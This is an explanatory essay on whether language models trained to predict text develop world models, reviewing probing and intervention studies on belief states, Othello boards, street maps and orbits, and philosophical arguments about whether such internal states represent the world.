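A language model may answer correctly because it worked out the answer or because it had stored it. To tell which, researchers look inside networks, often small ones trained on data whose hidden causes the researchers chose. This lets them directly test Chalmers's suggestion that good prediction ought to lead to world models.

### What the loss rewards

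Take a single passage of text. Let p(x) be the true probability that token x comes next, and q(x) the probability that the network gives it. The network's expected surprise splits into two parts:

−Σ p(x) log q(x) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

The first term on the right is the entropy, the uncertainty that remains however good the predictor is. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the network's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p for every token. Suppose two tokens could come next, with true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the network gives them 0.8 and 0.2. Its expected surprise is 0.362, of which 0.325 is entropy and 0.037 is divergence, the only part that training can remove.

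The loss over a whole body of text averages these sums, so common passages count for more than rare ones. A predictor with the lowest possible loss reproduces the true probabilities after every passage that can occur. (This treats text as coming from a source with fixed probabilities, which is an idealization.)

The divergence depends only on the network's output, so two networks that give the same probabilities have the same loss, however different they are inside. Rare situations also have little effect on the loss. An error that adds 2 units of surprise in one passage out of a thousand raises the average loss by only 0.002.

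### Keeping track of a hidden state

A hypothetical diary records each day as "dry" or "wet". The weather is in one of two states, settled or stormy, which the diary never mentions. A day is wet with probability 0.1 in the settled state and 0.6 in the stormy state. After each day, the state switches with probability 0.2. A reader who starts with no idea which state it is, and then reads "wet", should reason as follows.

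| Step | Settled | Stormy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before reading the word | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of "wet" in that state | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Product | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Product divided by the total, 0.35 | 0.143 | 0.857 |
| After a possible switch overnight | 0.286 | 0.714 |

The last row comes from 0.8 × 0.143 + 0.2 × 0.857 = 0.286. The chance that tomorrow's word is "wet" is now 0.286 × 0.1 + 0.714 × 0.6 = 0.457, up from 0.35. The same rule works for any number of hidden states:

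bⱼ′ = Σᵢ bᵢ P(word, j | i) / P(word)

Here bᵢ is the current probability of state i, P(word, j | i) is the chance that a process in state i produces the word and moves to state j, and P(word) is the total that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The chance of another wet day is about 42% after "dry, dry, dry, wet" and about 49% after four wet days. A predictor that uses only the last word gives the same probability in both cases, so its loss is higher than it needs to be. A table of every possible history would avoid this error, but 20 days already allow 2²⁰ histories, which is more than a million. A predictor that tracks one number, the current probability of a stormy spell, can predict as well as one that uses the whole table.

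Researchers call such a probability distribution over hidden states a belief state, without implying that the network believes anything in the ordinary sense. The argument establishes what information the best predictions depend on, but not how a network stores that information or whether training produces predictions that good.

### Belief states inside transformers

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues tested whether real networks contain belief states. They trained a small transformer on sequences of the letters A, B and C generated by a process with three hidden states. A belief state here is a set of three probabilities, one for each hidden state, that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. The points an ideal observer can reach form a fractal.

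The network had been trained only to predict the next letter. Shai and his co-authors recorded its activity, 64 numbers at each position, and used linear regression to look for a flat slice of it that matched the triangle. The slice they found showed the same fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training and still appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. It disappeared when they shuffled which belief went with which input.

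Three states are enough to produce these sequences, but predicting them well takes a far larger set of beliefs. Shai and colleagues draw on theory in which prediction is more complicated than generation, which makes precise Yudkowsky's point that predicting a writer can be harder than being that writer.

The fractal is weaker evidence than it looks, because each belief in this process corresponds to a different set of next-letter probabilities, which the network has to calculate anyway. A second process produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. An observer who doesn't know where the sequence started can be in 36 belief states, many of which imply the same probabilities for the next bit but different ones for later bits. Distances between the network's internal states closely followed distances between beliefs, with an R² (the share of variation that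 a fit accounts for) of 0.95. For distances between next-bit probabilities, R² was only 0.31. The network therefore kept distinctions that didn't affect the next token, though it spread them over several layers.

Real text depends on many hidden things, and tracking every combination of them quickly becomes impossible. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent hidden processes and gave each combination of their outputs a single arbitrary token. Tracking the joint state would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, but tracking each process separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activity. When the researchers added noise that made separate tracking less accurate, the networks still began with about ten dimensions and expanded only later. Something in the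 networks or their training favours dividing a problem into parts, even when this increases the loss. For data from two agents that respond to each other, *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports a similarly separate representation of each agent's belief state.

### From invented processes to language models

Nobody can list the hidden states behind English, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a known one. A language model wrote ordinary-looking text while Jerpelea pushed its internal activity in one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction lasted about 20 tokens on average, then changed to one of its two neighbours on an imaginary ring. Jerpelea then trained a new network with 110 million weights on the text alone. A probe of the new network's activity identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal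 observer with full access to the first model.

Much of that success came from recognizing the current nudge. A control network, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, did nearly as well on the same documents. But only the first network arranged the eight directions in the order of the ring. Of the 2,520 possible orders, the true one fitted its internal states best.

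Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested six existing language models with up to about nine billion weights. They gave them long strings of the letters F, Q and V generated by 40 hidden processes, 30 of which they had newly designed. Each model had to learn the process in context, and its predictions typically took 5,000 to 10,000 letters to settle. Probes recovered the belief states with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. When they replaced the part of a model's activity that encoded the belief with the version for a different history, the model's predictions moved towards those implied by that history. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect.

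This is good evidence that prediction can produce a general ability to track hidden states, beyond the particular states in the training data. But Balcells and colleagues chose processes that were fairly predictable and had distinctive belief geometry. In one of the larger models, typical accuracy only matched that of a rule that looks at the last three to five letters. Beliefs could also be readable from some internal feature that isn't a belief state.

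There is less evidence from ordinary text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for such shapes in pretrained language models. Only one candidate passed both a prediction test and an intervention test. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had more success with stories in *Stories in Space*. As a model processed a story, its expectations followed paths through a low-dimensional space, and altering the model's internal states changed those paths in ways that were predictable from the shape of the space.

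### The board inside a game predictor

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A written record of a game lists only the squares where players put their discs, so a reader must work out the discs' current colours to know which moves are legal.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to continue records of Othello games without telling it the rules, or even that there was a board. One version learned from four-fifths of a set of about 140,000 championship games, with the rest kept for testing, and another learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. On games outside the training data, the move it rated most likely was illegal 5.17% of the time in the championship version and 0.01% in the random-game version.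 To rule out memorization, the researchers trained another network after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the network's activity. A linear probe can only add up weighted activity, whereas a nonlinear probe can do some calculation of its own. The table gives the lowest error each type achieved at any layer.

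| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The same kind of nonlinear probe gained almost nothing on an untrained network, which also received the moves. This is evidence that the probe was not working out the board by itself. Li and colleagues also tested whether the network used the board information. They altered its activity until the probe's output showed a disc of the other colour on one square, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors per position without the intervention and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game could reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could hardly have stored the right moves for those boards, so it must have been calculating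 moves from its representation of the squares.

The linear probes did poorly because of the labels they were trained to predict. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds if it is trained to predict whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, instead of whether it is black or white. The network held the information in a simple form, but the researchers had looked for it using the categories a human would use.

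Othello is an unusually favourable case because the moves determine the board exactly, the rules never change, and in the random games every legal move was meant to be possible. Hardly any subject people write about is like that. Still, the network developed and used a representation of the state of the board, which never appeared in its data. Under a strict version of the "surface statistics" view, this should not happen.

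### Counting characters to predict a line break

Training on prediction can also produce complex mechanisms for a dull task, such as predicting line breaks in text with a fixed maximum line width. Suppose each line holds at most 60 characters, the current one has 53, and the next word is "squirrels". A space and nine letters won't fit, so the next token should be a line break. Because the model receives tokens rather than letters, it has to represent the length of each token, add up the lengths, infer the maximum width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of a word it hasn't produced yet.

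Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. The model represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position along a curve that winds through several dimensions of its internal activity. Different features are active along different stretches of the curve, much as certain cells in an animal's brain are active when the animal is in different places. Parts of the network then rotate the curve so that the current count can be compared with the line width. The team confirmed this account by altering the model's internal activity, and also found strings of characters that disrupt the count. The model had been through post-training too, but predicting line breaks is the sort of skill that pretraining rewards directly.

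*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) examined a similar task and found that its base model's character counts followed an idealized helix fairly well between 20 and 150 characters (R² = 0.69), but poorly between 20 and 300 (R² = 0.18). Removing the helix from one layer had little effect within the shorter range but increased errors on wider lines. A striking shape inside a network may therefore be only part of how the network does a task.

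### A street map that seemed incoherent

The strongest doubts about these world models come from tests of behaviour. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) first use a simple game to show that a high rate of legal moves can be weak evidence of a world model. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until all are full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time.

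They then trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a series of compass directions. Some networks learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and some from 91 million random walks. Nearly all the turns the networks predicted were legal, and 97% of the routes from the networks trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible.

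A coherent map also requires that any two routes to the same corner, with the same final destination, allow the same continuations. The networks scored between 0.05 and 0.50 on a test of this, where a perfect map scores 1. When the researchers drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, it included streets pointing in impossible directions and roads passing over other roads. Correct routes with random mistakes added at the network's error rate produced a much more accurate map. When the researchers replaced just 1% of turns at random, the shortest-route network's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. The random-walk network still managed 74% with three in four turns replaced. The researchers concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map".

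Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-walk network. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the network's activity, with at least 90% accuracy, when the taxi was there. They also changed the taxi's position on this map by subtracting the pattern for one intersection and adding the pattern for another next to the destination. In 93% of 200 tests, the network then chose the correct turn from the new position. It never did so without the edit, and did so in 8% of cases when they used patterns for random intersections.

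The errors arose because the network packs thousands of intersections into a few hundred dimensions, so their patterns overlap. When the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can overpower it, and the network may choose a turn that is legal only at that intersection. The signal became especially weak in rides that had lasted at least 60 moves and were still at least 20 moves from the destination. Such positions made up 5.4% of the test but only 0.1% of rides like those used for training, so mistakes in them had hardly affected the loss.

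Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of rides with no illegal moves from 91.5% to 97.3% and the score on the continuation test from 0.524 to 0.691. The repair was partial and applied to only one of the three kinds of network.

| Training routes | Score for matching continuations (Vafa and colleagues) | Intersections readable with at least 90% accuracy (Beckmann and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
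| Shortest | 0.10 | 12.7% |
| Shortest with altered distances | 0.05 | 17.1% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99.6% |

The original criticism therefore still holds for the networks that were best at finding short routes. Efficient drivers use a limited set of routes, which a network can predict without a full map, whereas random walks reach each corner in many ways. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello, where the network trained on random games passed their tests and the one trained on championship games failed.

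The training objective also made a difference. Beckmann and colleagues compared two networks of the same size trained on random walks, one of which also had to predict its own next internal state. A probe recovered 94.8% of street connections from the network with this added objective, compared with 81.9% from the one that predicted only the next token.

### Orbits without Newton's law

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler used the elliptical shape of the planets' orbits to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that also governs falling objects and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits makes the same advance.

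Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, a total of 20 billion tokens. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, reasoning that a network that already relied on Newton's laws should learn this easily. Its force predictions were poor. When the researchers used a program that searches for formulas to summarize these predictions, it produced a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. Newton's force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. In one sample, the best formula for the network's forces was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which leaves out distance. The same method recovered the correct law when applied to a model that received the true masses, positions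 and velocities.

They also trained Othello networks further to output the whole board. These boards often contained mistakes, but they frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. The networks seemed to have learned enough of the board to predict the next move. The taxi network similarly represented intersections with the same legal turns in similar ways. Beckmann and his co-authors think this helped, because confusing two such intersections rarely led to an illegal turn.

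*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the orbit result to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token. The tokens didn't indicate that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001, and the network never fully learned how the bins were arranged. Without accurate positions, it could hardly calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

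Liu and colleagues gave their networks ordinary coordinates and added some noise during training so that the networks learned to handle their own errors. What these networks learned depended on how many earlier positions they received as input.

| Positions visible | Fit for the shape of the ellipse (R²) | Fit for the force (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.998 | About 0.9 |
| 2 | About 0.9 | About 0.999 |

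A network given many of a planet's past positions predicted the next one by fitting an ellipse and extending it, while a network given only two positions came to represent the gravitational force. The first network predicted more accurately, so lower error favoured Kepler's method over Newton's.

This reply shows that transformers can come to represent a force, but it doesn't overturn the original finding. The networks predicted coordinates directly instead of choosing among tokens. The sun never moved and its mass never changed, so the force depended only on the planet's position. The probes show that the force can be read from the network, but they don't show that the network can apply Newton's law to a new kind of problem. Similarly, natural selection produced people who could catch a ball long before anyone knew the law that governs its flight.

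### The same picture from two kinds of network

All these experiments test whether a network represents the right things. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) examines how well a network organizes them, and directly compares evolved networks with trained ones.

The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they found interesting. Each picture was the output of a network that took the coordinates of a point and returned its colour. The networks started small and grew over the generations, and nobody set a final picture as the goal. One lineage produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and his co-authors used gradient descent to train another network to produce the same picture. Because the input is a position in the picture, they could display the activity of every internal unit as a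 picture and see how each network built the skull.

The two networks produced the same output but had very different internal structures. The trained one had what the researchers call a "fractured entangled representation". A fractured representation splits one idea into several unconnected copies, as if a program contained separate code for addition in physics and addition in accounting, so improving one copy doesn't improve the other. An entangled representation mixes things that ought to be independent, so that changing a person's hair colour in a picture might also change the leaves behind them. The evolved networks largely avoided both problems. Varying individual weights was a much better way to vary the underlying ideas in the picture when the network had less fracture and entanglement.

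The experiment doesn't show whether evolution organizes knowledge better than gradient descent does, because Picbreeder also had human judges, growing networks and no fixed target. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the fixed target causes the disorder, and expect evolutionary algorithms that pursue one to produce the same result. If they are right, the comparison with natural selection depends on whether fitness is more like a fixed target or an open-ended search. Since what succeeds in nature keeps changing while a training text doesn't, next-token training may lack something that helped evolution produce well-organized minds.

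The evidence for this is slight. Each network encodes only one picture. The paper calls this setting a "toy domain" and presents the extension to language models as a hypothesis. The 2026 experiments by Shai and colleagues also suggest the opposite, since gradient descent on a prediction task separated five hidden processes that were mixed together in the data. But those processes were independent by design, and the networks had plenty of examples of them. Kumar and his co-authors expect fracture to cause harm where examples are sparse, which those experiments didn't test.

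The two skull networks show that one well-organized representation and several overlapping fragments can produce the same output. Low loss still favours tracking hidden causes that affect what comes next, as the results on belief states and Othello show. But the loss doesn't determine how neatly a network encodes those causes or how far its knowledge extends beyond the training data. These also depend on the network's design, the variety of its data and the course of training. Two language models with equal loss could therefore differ in how well they handle a problem that almost never occurs in text.

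## Whether such states represent the world or only serve the score

Networks trained to predict can develop internal states that match a game board or a street map, and they use those states. But gradient descent kept the states because they lowered the loss, so a sceptic can accept all the experiments and still say that the states only serve the score and aren't about anything beyond text. The same doubt applies to animals, since selection kept the ways of perceiving that helped them reproduce.

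### Fitness beats truth

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that selection doesn't favour accurate perception. As *Scientists in silico?* (2017) explains, he compares perception to a computer desktop, where an icon lets someone open a file without showing what the file really is. In his view, the objects we see are useful like icons and reveal as little about reality.

Some of his evidence comes from simulated evolution. In *Building the Observer into the System* (2014), Mark, Marion and Hoffman reported that agents responding only to payoffs outcompeted agents responding to the actual distribution of resources.

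An invented example shows how this can happen. An animal needs some salt, but too much is as bad as too little. The plants it eats have four equally common salt levels, and its senses can send only two signals.

| Salt level | Payoff | Signal if tuned to quantity | Signal if tuned to payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Low | Bad |
| 2 | 6 | Low | Good |
| 3 | 6 | High | Good |
| 4 | 0 | High | Bad |

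At each meal the animal finds two plants and eats one. If its senses are tuned to quantity, it averages 3, because "low" and "high" plants are both worth 3 on average. If they are tuned to payoff, it gets 6 unless both plants are bad, which happens a quarter of the time, so it averages 4.5. If offspring are proportional to payoff, the ratio of payoff-tuned animals to the others grows by a factor of 1.5 each generation. Starting from 1% of the population, the payoff-tuned animals would make up 97% after 20 generations.

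Hoffman and his colleagues later proved a theorem called "Fitness Beats Truth". *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) summarizes it as a contest between two animals with the same sense data. The "truth-first" animal works out the most likely state of the world and acts on it, while the "fitness-first" animal uses the data only to maximize its payoff. In the model, the fitness-first animal always drives the truth-first animal to extinction.

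The truth-first animal is handicapped because it treats the most likely state of the world as certain, which accuracy doesn't require. Suppose a rustle in the grass comes from the wind nine times in ten and from a snake once. An animal that settles on "wind" and stays put is usually right, but a snake will soon kill it. An animal with accurate probabilities for both could still run, because a bite does far more harm than an unnecessary sprint.

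*On the Evolution of Subjective Experience* (2020) calls the theorem's basic result circular, since evolution favours whatever improves fitness. It also objects that the theorem gives no guidance on how to find the features that matter for fitness. In the salt example, no sense organ detects payoff directly, so the "good" signal has to come from something in the plant. That signal carries the information that the salt level is 2 or 3, so the payoff-tuned animal perceives something true about the plant even though it doesn't perceive the exact amount of salt.

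### One set of senses for many needs

The result also depends on how limited the senses are. If the animal could tell all four levels apart, perceiving quantity wouldn't put it at a disadvantage, because it could learn that levels 2 and 3 are the good ones. *Evolving useful delusions* (2014) says that agents will tune perception to fitness if perception takes substantial resources. In *The evolution of lossy compression* (2015), processing and errors both reduce fitness, so finer perception helps only up to a point.

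Another reply is that animals need the same information for many purposes. *When Does Less Information Pay?* (2026) cites a 2022 paper by Berke and colleagues, whose title states the finding from their evolutionary simulations: "Flexible goals require that inflexible perceptual systems produce veridical representations". "Veridical" means accurate, and a perceptual system is inflexible if its signals don't change with the goal. Suppose the salt-eater needs more salt than usual while nursing and less when ill, and that all three conditions are equally common.

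| Condition | Levels worth 6 | Average payoff if tuned to quantity | Average payoff if tuned to ordinary needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 and 3 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Nursing | 3 and 4 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Ill | 1 and 2 | 4.5 | 3 |
| All three | | 4 | 3.5 |

The animal that perceives quantity now wins, although its senses are no finer than before. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* makes the related argument that vision requires accurate internal models, so "fitness needs truth".

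A network in pretraining also has many uses for the same fact. Tokyo's position helps it predict a flight time, a time zone or the path of a typhoon. If one internal state serves all of these, that state is more useful if it matches the city's actual position. When a network has only one use for a fact, it may develop something closer to the salt-eater's "good" and "bad". The network that learned taxi routes, for example, formed similar representations of intersections with the same legal turns.

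The philosopher Alvin Plantinga extends the worry from perception to all beliefs. He argues that if unguided evolution shaped our minds for survival rather than truth, we have reason to distrust everything we believe, including the theory of evolution.

### The frog and the fly

A coffee stain that matched a map of Tokyo by chance wouldn't be about Tokyo, so a state needs more than a match to represent something. According to selected-effect theories, which the philosopher Ruth Millikan did much to develop, representation also depends on history. A trait's selected-effect function is whatever it did in the past that explains why it still exists. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have them.

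The standard example is a frog that snaps at small dark things flying past, some of which are specks of dirt. The reflex survived because enough of those things were flies, which fed the frog's ancestors. Catching flies is therefore the reflex's function, and a frog that snaps at dirt has made a mistake. If the frog's visual state were instead about whatever triggers it, the frog could never be wrong.

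These theorists disagree about what the state represents. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, cite Karen Neander's view that the similar state in a toad represents something small, dark and moving. On that view, a toad that snaps at a moving speck of dirt has perceived it correctly. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, follows Nicholas Shea, who describes the frog's task as catching flies, or nutritious objects, and who, like Neander, does not think the state is about reproduction.

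Having a function isn't enough for representation, since hearts have one and represent nothing. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains Millikan's further condition with the honeybee's dance. The dance's function is to lead other bees to nectar. It works because features of the dance correspond to where the nectar is, and if the correspondence fails, the bees go to the wrong place. For Millikan, a thing represents when it performs its function by means of such a correspondence. The dance thus serves reproduction by representing a location. A language model's state could likewise serve the score by representing the world, so a critic who denies that it represents has to show that it serves the score in some other way.

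### A state that tracks where Tokyo is

Suppose that a language model enters a certain internal state whenever a text mentions Tokyo, and that this state matches the city's latitude and longitude. The state helps the model continue sentences such as "The flight from Tokyo to Seoul takes about two and a half". Does the state represent Tokyo's location?

Goldstein and Levinstein would probably say that a state can both represent the world and serve the score. They argue that the function of a configuration of weights is its role in reducing the loss, much as the function of an evolved trait is its role in raising fitness. Mutation is random and gradient descent isn't, but they think this makes no difference, because both processes provide a standard for when something is working normally. They add that representing the world can be a means of predicting text. If the weights lowered the loss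 by putting the model into a state that tracks Tokyo's position, that state represents the position. Their definition of function doesn't settle whether the weights did this, because a state that tracked only which words appear near "Tokyo" could also lower the loss. They therefore rely on experiments to show what the model tracks.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that a model's internal state represents Tokyo only if it carries information about Tokyo and training selected it for carrying that information. They think the first condition is easy to meet, because Tokyo affected people, people wrote about it, and the model learned from what they wrote.

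For the second condition, they distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from ultimate functions that it performs by predicting, such as describing things accurately. Their clearest case is post-training in which judges rank a model's answers only by how true they are, and training makes the truer answers more likely. If a state helps because it represents Tokyo's location correctly, it then has the function of carrying that information. The model may still get some cities wrong, just as frogs sometimes catch dirt instead of food.

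Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more cautiously, that pretraining alone can sometimes give a state the function of representing something in the world. There are many more ways of writing about facts than there are facts, so a network with limited capacity does better to track the facts themselves, as in Chalmers's subway example. They expect this only in limited domains, and their main example is Othello, where the rules are fixed. Geography is nearly as fixed, so the location of a city is one of the more promising cases outside games.

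In a 2026 post about the paper on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's states might represent the world in "alien" ways that don't match human concepts. A reader compared this with Hoffman's theory. The salt-eater is a simple example, since its "good" signal groups levels 2 and 3 together and it has no separate signal for "salty". A model might similarly group cities by how they affect a text, putting island cities together because people rarely write about driving to them.

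Williams thinks that a model's success depends on what its training reinforced. Pretraining reinforces probable continuations, so giving the most probable one doesn't count as a mistake, even if it is false. He imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is wrong if its task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to predict what people write. Fine-tuning can add the task of naming the capital when human raters judge answers partly by whether they are true.

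The same test works for locations. Suppose every atlas puts a remote city 100 kilometres too far east, and every writer copies the atlases. A pretrained model that has learned the false position predicts the text perfectly, so by the standard of pretraining it has made no error. Williams leaves open whether its internal states are only about text. A model might work out the real facts as a step towards a probable answer, for example when it has to imitate someone who is bad at geography. It might instead rely directly on patterns among words. He thinks only experiments can show which it does.

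Grindrod doubts that pretraining gives a model any function that involves the world. He points out that a network could learn to predict an elaborate artificial language whose words referred to nothing. Such a network might contain a state with the same two numbers as our Tokyo state, so good prediction doesn't prove that a state is about the world. But selected-effect theorists already accept that identical states can differ in content if their histories differ. And if the artificial language described thousands of mutually consistent distances, its inventor presumably worked from some layout, which the network's state would track.

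Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a stranger consequence of relying on history. If an untrained network happened by chance to have exactly the same weights as a trained one, it would print the same sentences about Tokyo, but on their account its states would represent nothing. Some people will see this as a reason to reject the theory. If the theory is right, nobody can tell what a state represents from the weights alone.

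Grindrod also finds it odd that fine-tuning, which he calls "a relatively marginal procedure", could determine whether a state is about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system's states have meaning is a separate question from how impressive the system is, since quite simple organisms have meaningful states. They don't claim that such states amount to understanding, and note that neurons in the visual cortex represent edges without understanding what an edge is.

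A harder problem for them is that fine-tuning may leave the Tokyo state as it was. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) holds that current alignment techniques control a model's output without significantly changing its internal representations. If so, it is hard to say that fine-tuning selected the state. By the standard Grzankowski and his co-authors applied to WD-40, a new use without redevelopment doesn't create a new function. The case for states that represent the world would then depend mainly on pretraining, about which Coelho Mollo and Millière are least confident.

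Grindrod himself thinks that models use words meaningfully, for a different reason. He draws on a distinction made by the philosopher Gareth Evans. Some people deal directly with a thing and keep information about it up to date, while others only use its name. Someone who has never been to Tokyo can still refer to it because others have been there. Grindrod puts language models in the second group. On this view, the word "Tokyo" in a model's output has its usual meaning, but that doesn't settle what the internal state represents.

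### If every state only predicts tokens

The sceptic's argument from training has three steps:

1. A state's function is whatever explains why the process that shaped it kept it.
2. Training kept every state in the network because it helped to predict tokens.
3. So the only function of every state is to predict tokens, and none of them is about anything else.

By the same reasoning, the only function of a frog's eyes, heart and ears is reproduction, because selection kept them for helping frogs to reproduce, and the frog's visual state isn't about flies. Biologists would then be unable to say what a failing heart and a deaf ear are each failing to do. They avoid this problem by asking how each part helped. The heart pumped blood, and the visual state picked out flies. We can also ask how the Tokyo state helped to predict tokens, and the answer may be that it tracked where Tokyo is. The argument's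 third step rules out this answer without giving a reason.

Anyone who accepts the argument for networks therefore has to explain why it fails for frogs. The best available answer is that the flies themselves affected the frog's score, whereas only the text affects the score in pretraining. A frog that snapped at dirt went hungry, however much the dirt looked like a fly. But if every atlas misplaces a city, a model that puts it in the right place will have a higher loss, and training will push it towards the error.

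This difference is important, but it doesn't rule out that the state represents the city. The table compares how the two states contribute to their scores.

| | Frog | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Fact in the world | A fly is passing | Where Tokyo is |
| What the system receives | An image on the retina | The earlier words |
| What the score depends on | Food in the stomach | The next word |

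The frog's state is useful because the fly causes both the image and the meal. Similarly, the model's state is useful because Tokyo's position influences both the earlier words and the next one. Once we hold the next word fixed, Tokyo's actual position makes no difference to the loss, and a sceptic might conclude that the model's state isn't about Tokyo. But once we hold the food in the frog's stomach fixed, the fly makes no difference to the frog's fitness, so by the same reasoning the frog's state wouldn't be about flies either.

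The sceptic could still be right about some of a model's states and wrong about others. A swallowed fly almost always becomes food, but facts reach a model through writers, who may all repeat the same mistake. When writers are usually right, as they are about the positions of large cities, a good explanation of how a state lowers the loss is that it tracks the world. When they share an error, as with the saying that bats are blind, a state that matches their claim is more plausibly about what people say.

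Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model's internal states represent the world or only serve the score. Researchers would adjust the model's internal activity to fit either the real world or patterns in the text more closely, and see which adjustment improved its performance more. This requires cases where the two differ, such as London and New York, which appear together in text far more often than their distance would suggest. Researchers should measure a pretrained model's performance by how probable its answers are, and that of a model fine-tuned for accuracy by how true they are.

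Williams describes a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues that carried out part of this test. They used a probe to read a city's coordinates from the activity of two pretrained models. When they pushed the activity away from the correct coordinates, the models became much worse at identifying which country a city was in. Pushing it towards the correct coordinates helped slightly. Williams objects that the study scored answers by truth instead of probability, though for well-known cities the true answer is usually also the most probable one. His more serious objection is that the researchers didn't try adjusting the activity to fit patterns in the text, so their result can't show whether the models map where cities are or how people write about them.
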